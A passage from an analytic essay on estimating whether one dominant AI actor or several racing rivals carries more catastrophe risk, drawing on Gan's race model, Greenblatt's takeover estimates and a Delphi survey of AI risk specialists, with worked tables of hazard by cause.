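Race models can give a value only for misalignment, because they leave out war, misuse and power seizure. Comparing a lone developer with three racing labs in Gan's model implies a ratio of cumulative hazards of 0.04 or 0.13. Using 0.04 as the misalignment multiplier in the worked example lowers the overall multiplier only to 0.73, and using 0.13 lowers it to 0.77. Even an almost perfectly careful developer leaves most of the hazard in place, because nearly all of what remains is power seizure.

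Gan's results also depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. In the model, labs race because each wants to win the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger. If a leader's rivals gave up hope of winning, the first reason would disappear, but the second might not. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize cuts the labs' cumulative hazard to about 0.09 of its previous level. If the risk is 25 percent, it cuts the hazard only to about 0.4 of that level, and at about 12 percent it makes no difference.

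Below that level, no amount of rivalry over the prize can produce the speed Gan assumes for the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, which is below that level. The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should carry a higher risk. Still, a very small multiplier from a model whose main case starts at 75 percent is a poor guide for someone who thinks the danger is moderate.

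The starting figures are judgements, and Gan calls them illustrative. A multiplier from this model therefore combines expert opinion with some economics. The historical record supports a multiplier above 1 for power seizure but doesn't provide a figure, so it can't replace that opinion.

### What experts have estimated

Expert forecasts often depend more on how much effort people make to reduce the risk than on how many actors there are. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sets out five plans with decreasing levels of political will. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious plan and 75 percent when hardly anyone tries to reduce it. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards that differ by a factor of about 19.

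A dominant actor that followed the best plan, compared with rivals who hardly tried, would have a misalignment multiplier of about 0.05. If the rivals followed the best plan and the dominant actor hardly tried, the multiplier would be 19. Differences in effort can therefore change the multiplier more than most guesses about dominance would, so a forecaster who gives a value for m has to say how hard each side is trying.

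Cooperation among rivals wouldn't reduce the comparison hazard to zero. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which each country regulates its own AI companies and can verify what the others are doing. They report that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under that plan.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries assessed risks including concentrated power and racing. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

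| Risk | Experts who knew the field | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Dividing the first row by the second, after converting the probabilities into cumulative hazards, gives 1.1 for business as usual and 1.6 with countermeasures, but neither figure is a value of m. The experts described two dangers in one expected future, whereas m compares a dominated world with a world of rivals. A race could also cause the concentration of power, in which case the same disaster might appear in both rows.

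The study also uses "catastrophic" much more loosely. More than a million deaths or a financial loss of over 100 billion dollars qualifies. Its definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert defended a high rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38 percent of the S&P 500 share index. That may be a serious problem, but it is far less extreme than permanent rule by a tiny group.

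Saeri and colleagues' scale puts a permanent authoritarian regime at the same level as one million deaths, but they acknowledge that it might be as bad as more than 100 million. They also warn against adding risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, and adding those chances would give a total of at least 180 percent.

The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was one of the risks they disagreed about most, because there are no past cases to count.

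Specialists in the study see concentrated power and competition as dangers of similar size, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. This gives some support for a range of values for the multiplier, m, on both sides of 1 over a confident value above or below it.

The experts also expected practical countermeasures to do more about racing than about power centralisation. In their estimates, the cumulative hazard from competitive dynamics fell by 60 percent, and that from power centralisation by about 41 percent. The two risks started at nearly the same level, so neither had much more room to fall. However, the experts may have imagined different countermeasures, because the survey described them only briefly.

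If they are right, it matters which world of rivals a simulation uses for comparison. Suppose that in the worked example, rivals agreed on measures that halved their misalignment hazard to 0.3 percent, bringing their total hazard to 1.0 percent a year. The dominant actor's hazard of 1.22 percent would then give a multiplier of 1.22 instead of 0.94, although nothing about the dominant actor had changed.

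A survey to measure m would ask each expert how likely a catastrophe is over a given period if one actor is already dominant, and how likely it is over the same period if several rivals remain. It would hold the speed of AI progress and the level of safety effort fixed, and ask about each cause separately. If an expert said 20 percent over twenty years with a dominant actor and 15 percent with several rivals, the cumulative hazards would be 0.223 and 0.163, and their ratio, m, would be about 1.4.

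### How to report the result

A simulation of dominance should report results for multipliers both below and above 1. Running it at 0.5, 1 and 2 is a reasonable minimum, with the danger of the transition as a separate input. A modeller who has reasons to favour one side of 1 can give them and weight the values accordingly, but should still report results for the other side.

The break-even values are often more useful than the central result because readers can compare them with their own beliefs. The result changes sign at a misalignment multiplier of 0.63, or at a 19 percent chance of disaster in the transition. The report should also state which outcomes count as catastrophes, what the rivals are assumed to be doing about safety, and whether the baseline forecasts already allow for dominance.

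The total can hide changes in the risk from individual causes. The table gives the chance that each cause produces a catastrophe within fifty years in the worked example, assuming the transition carries no danger.

| Cause | Nobody can become dominant | Dominance possible, misalignment × 1.5 | Dominance possible, misalignment × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 22.1% | 25.7% | 17.3% |
| War | 11.0% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
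| Misuse and accidents | 11.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Power seizure | 3.7% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| **Total** | **47.8%** | **53.7%** | **46.8%** |

In the last column, dominance lowers the total by only one percentage point, but it raises the chance of a permanent power seizure from 3.7 to 15.2 percent while making war and misalignment less likely. The chance of a seizure is even higher than in the middle column because more worlds survive the other dangers long enough to have one. A government that saw only the total would have no reason to try to prevent power seizures, even though they cause almost a third of all catastrophes in this version of the example.
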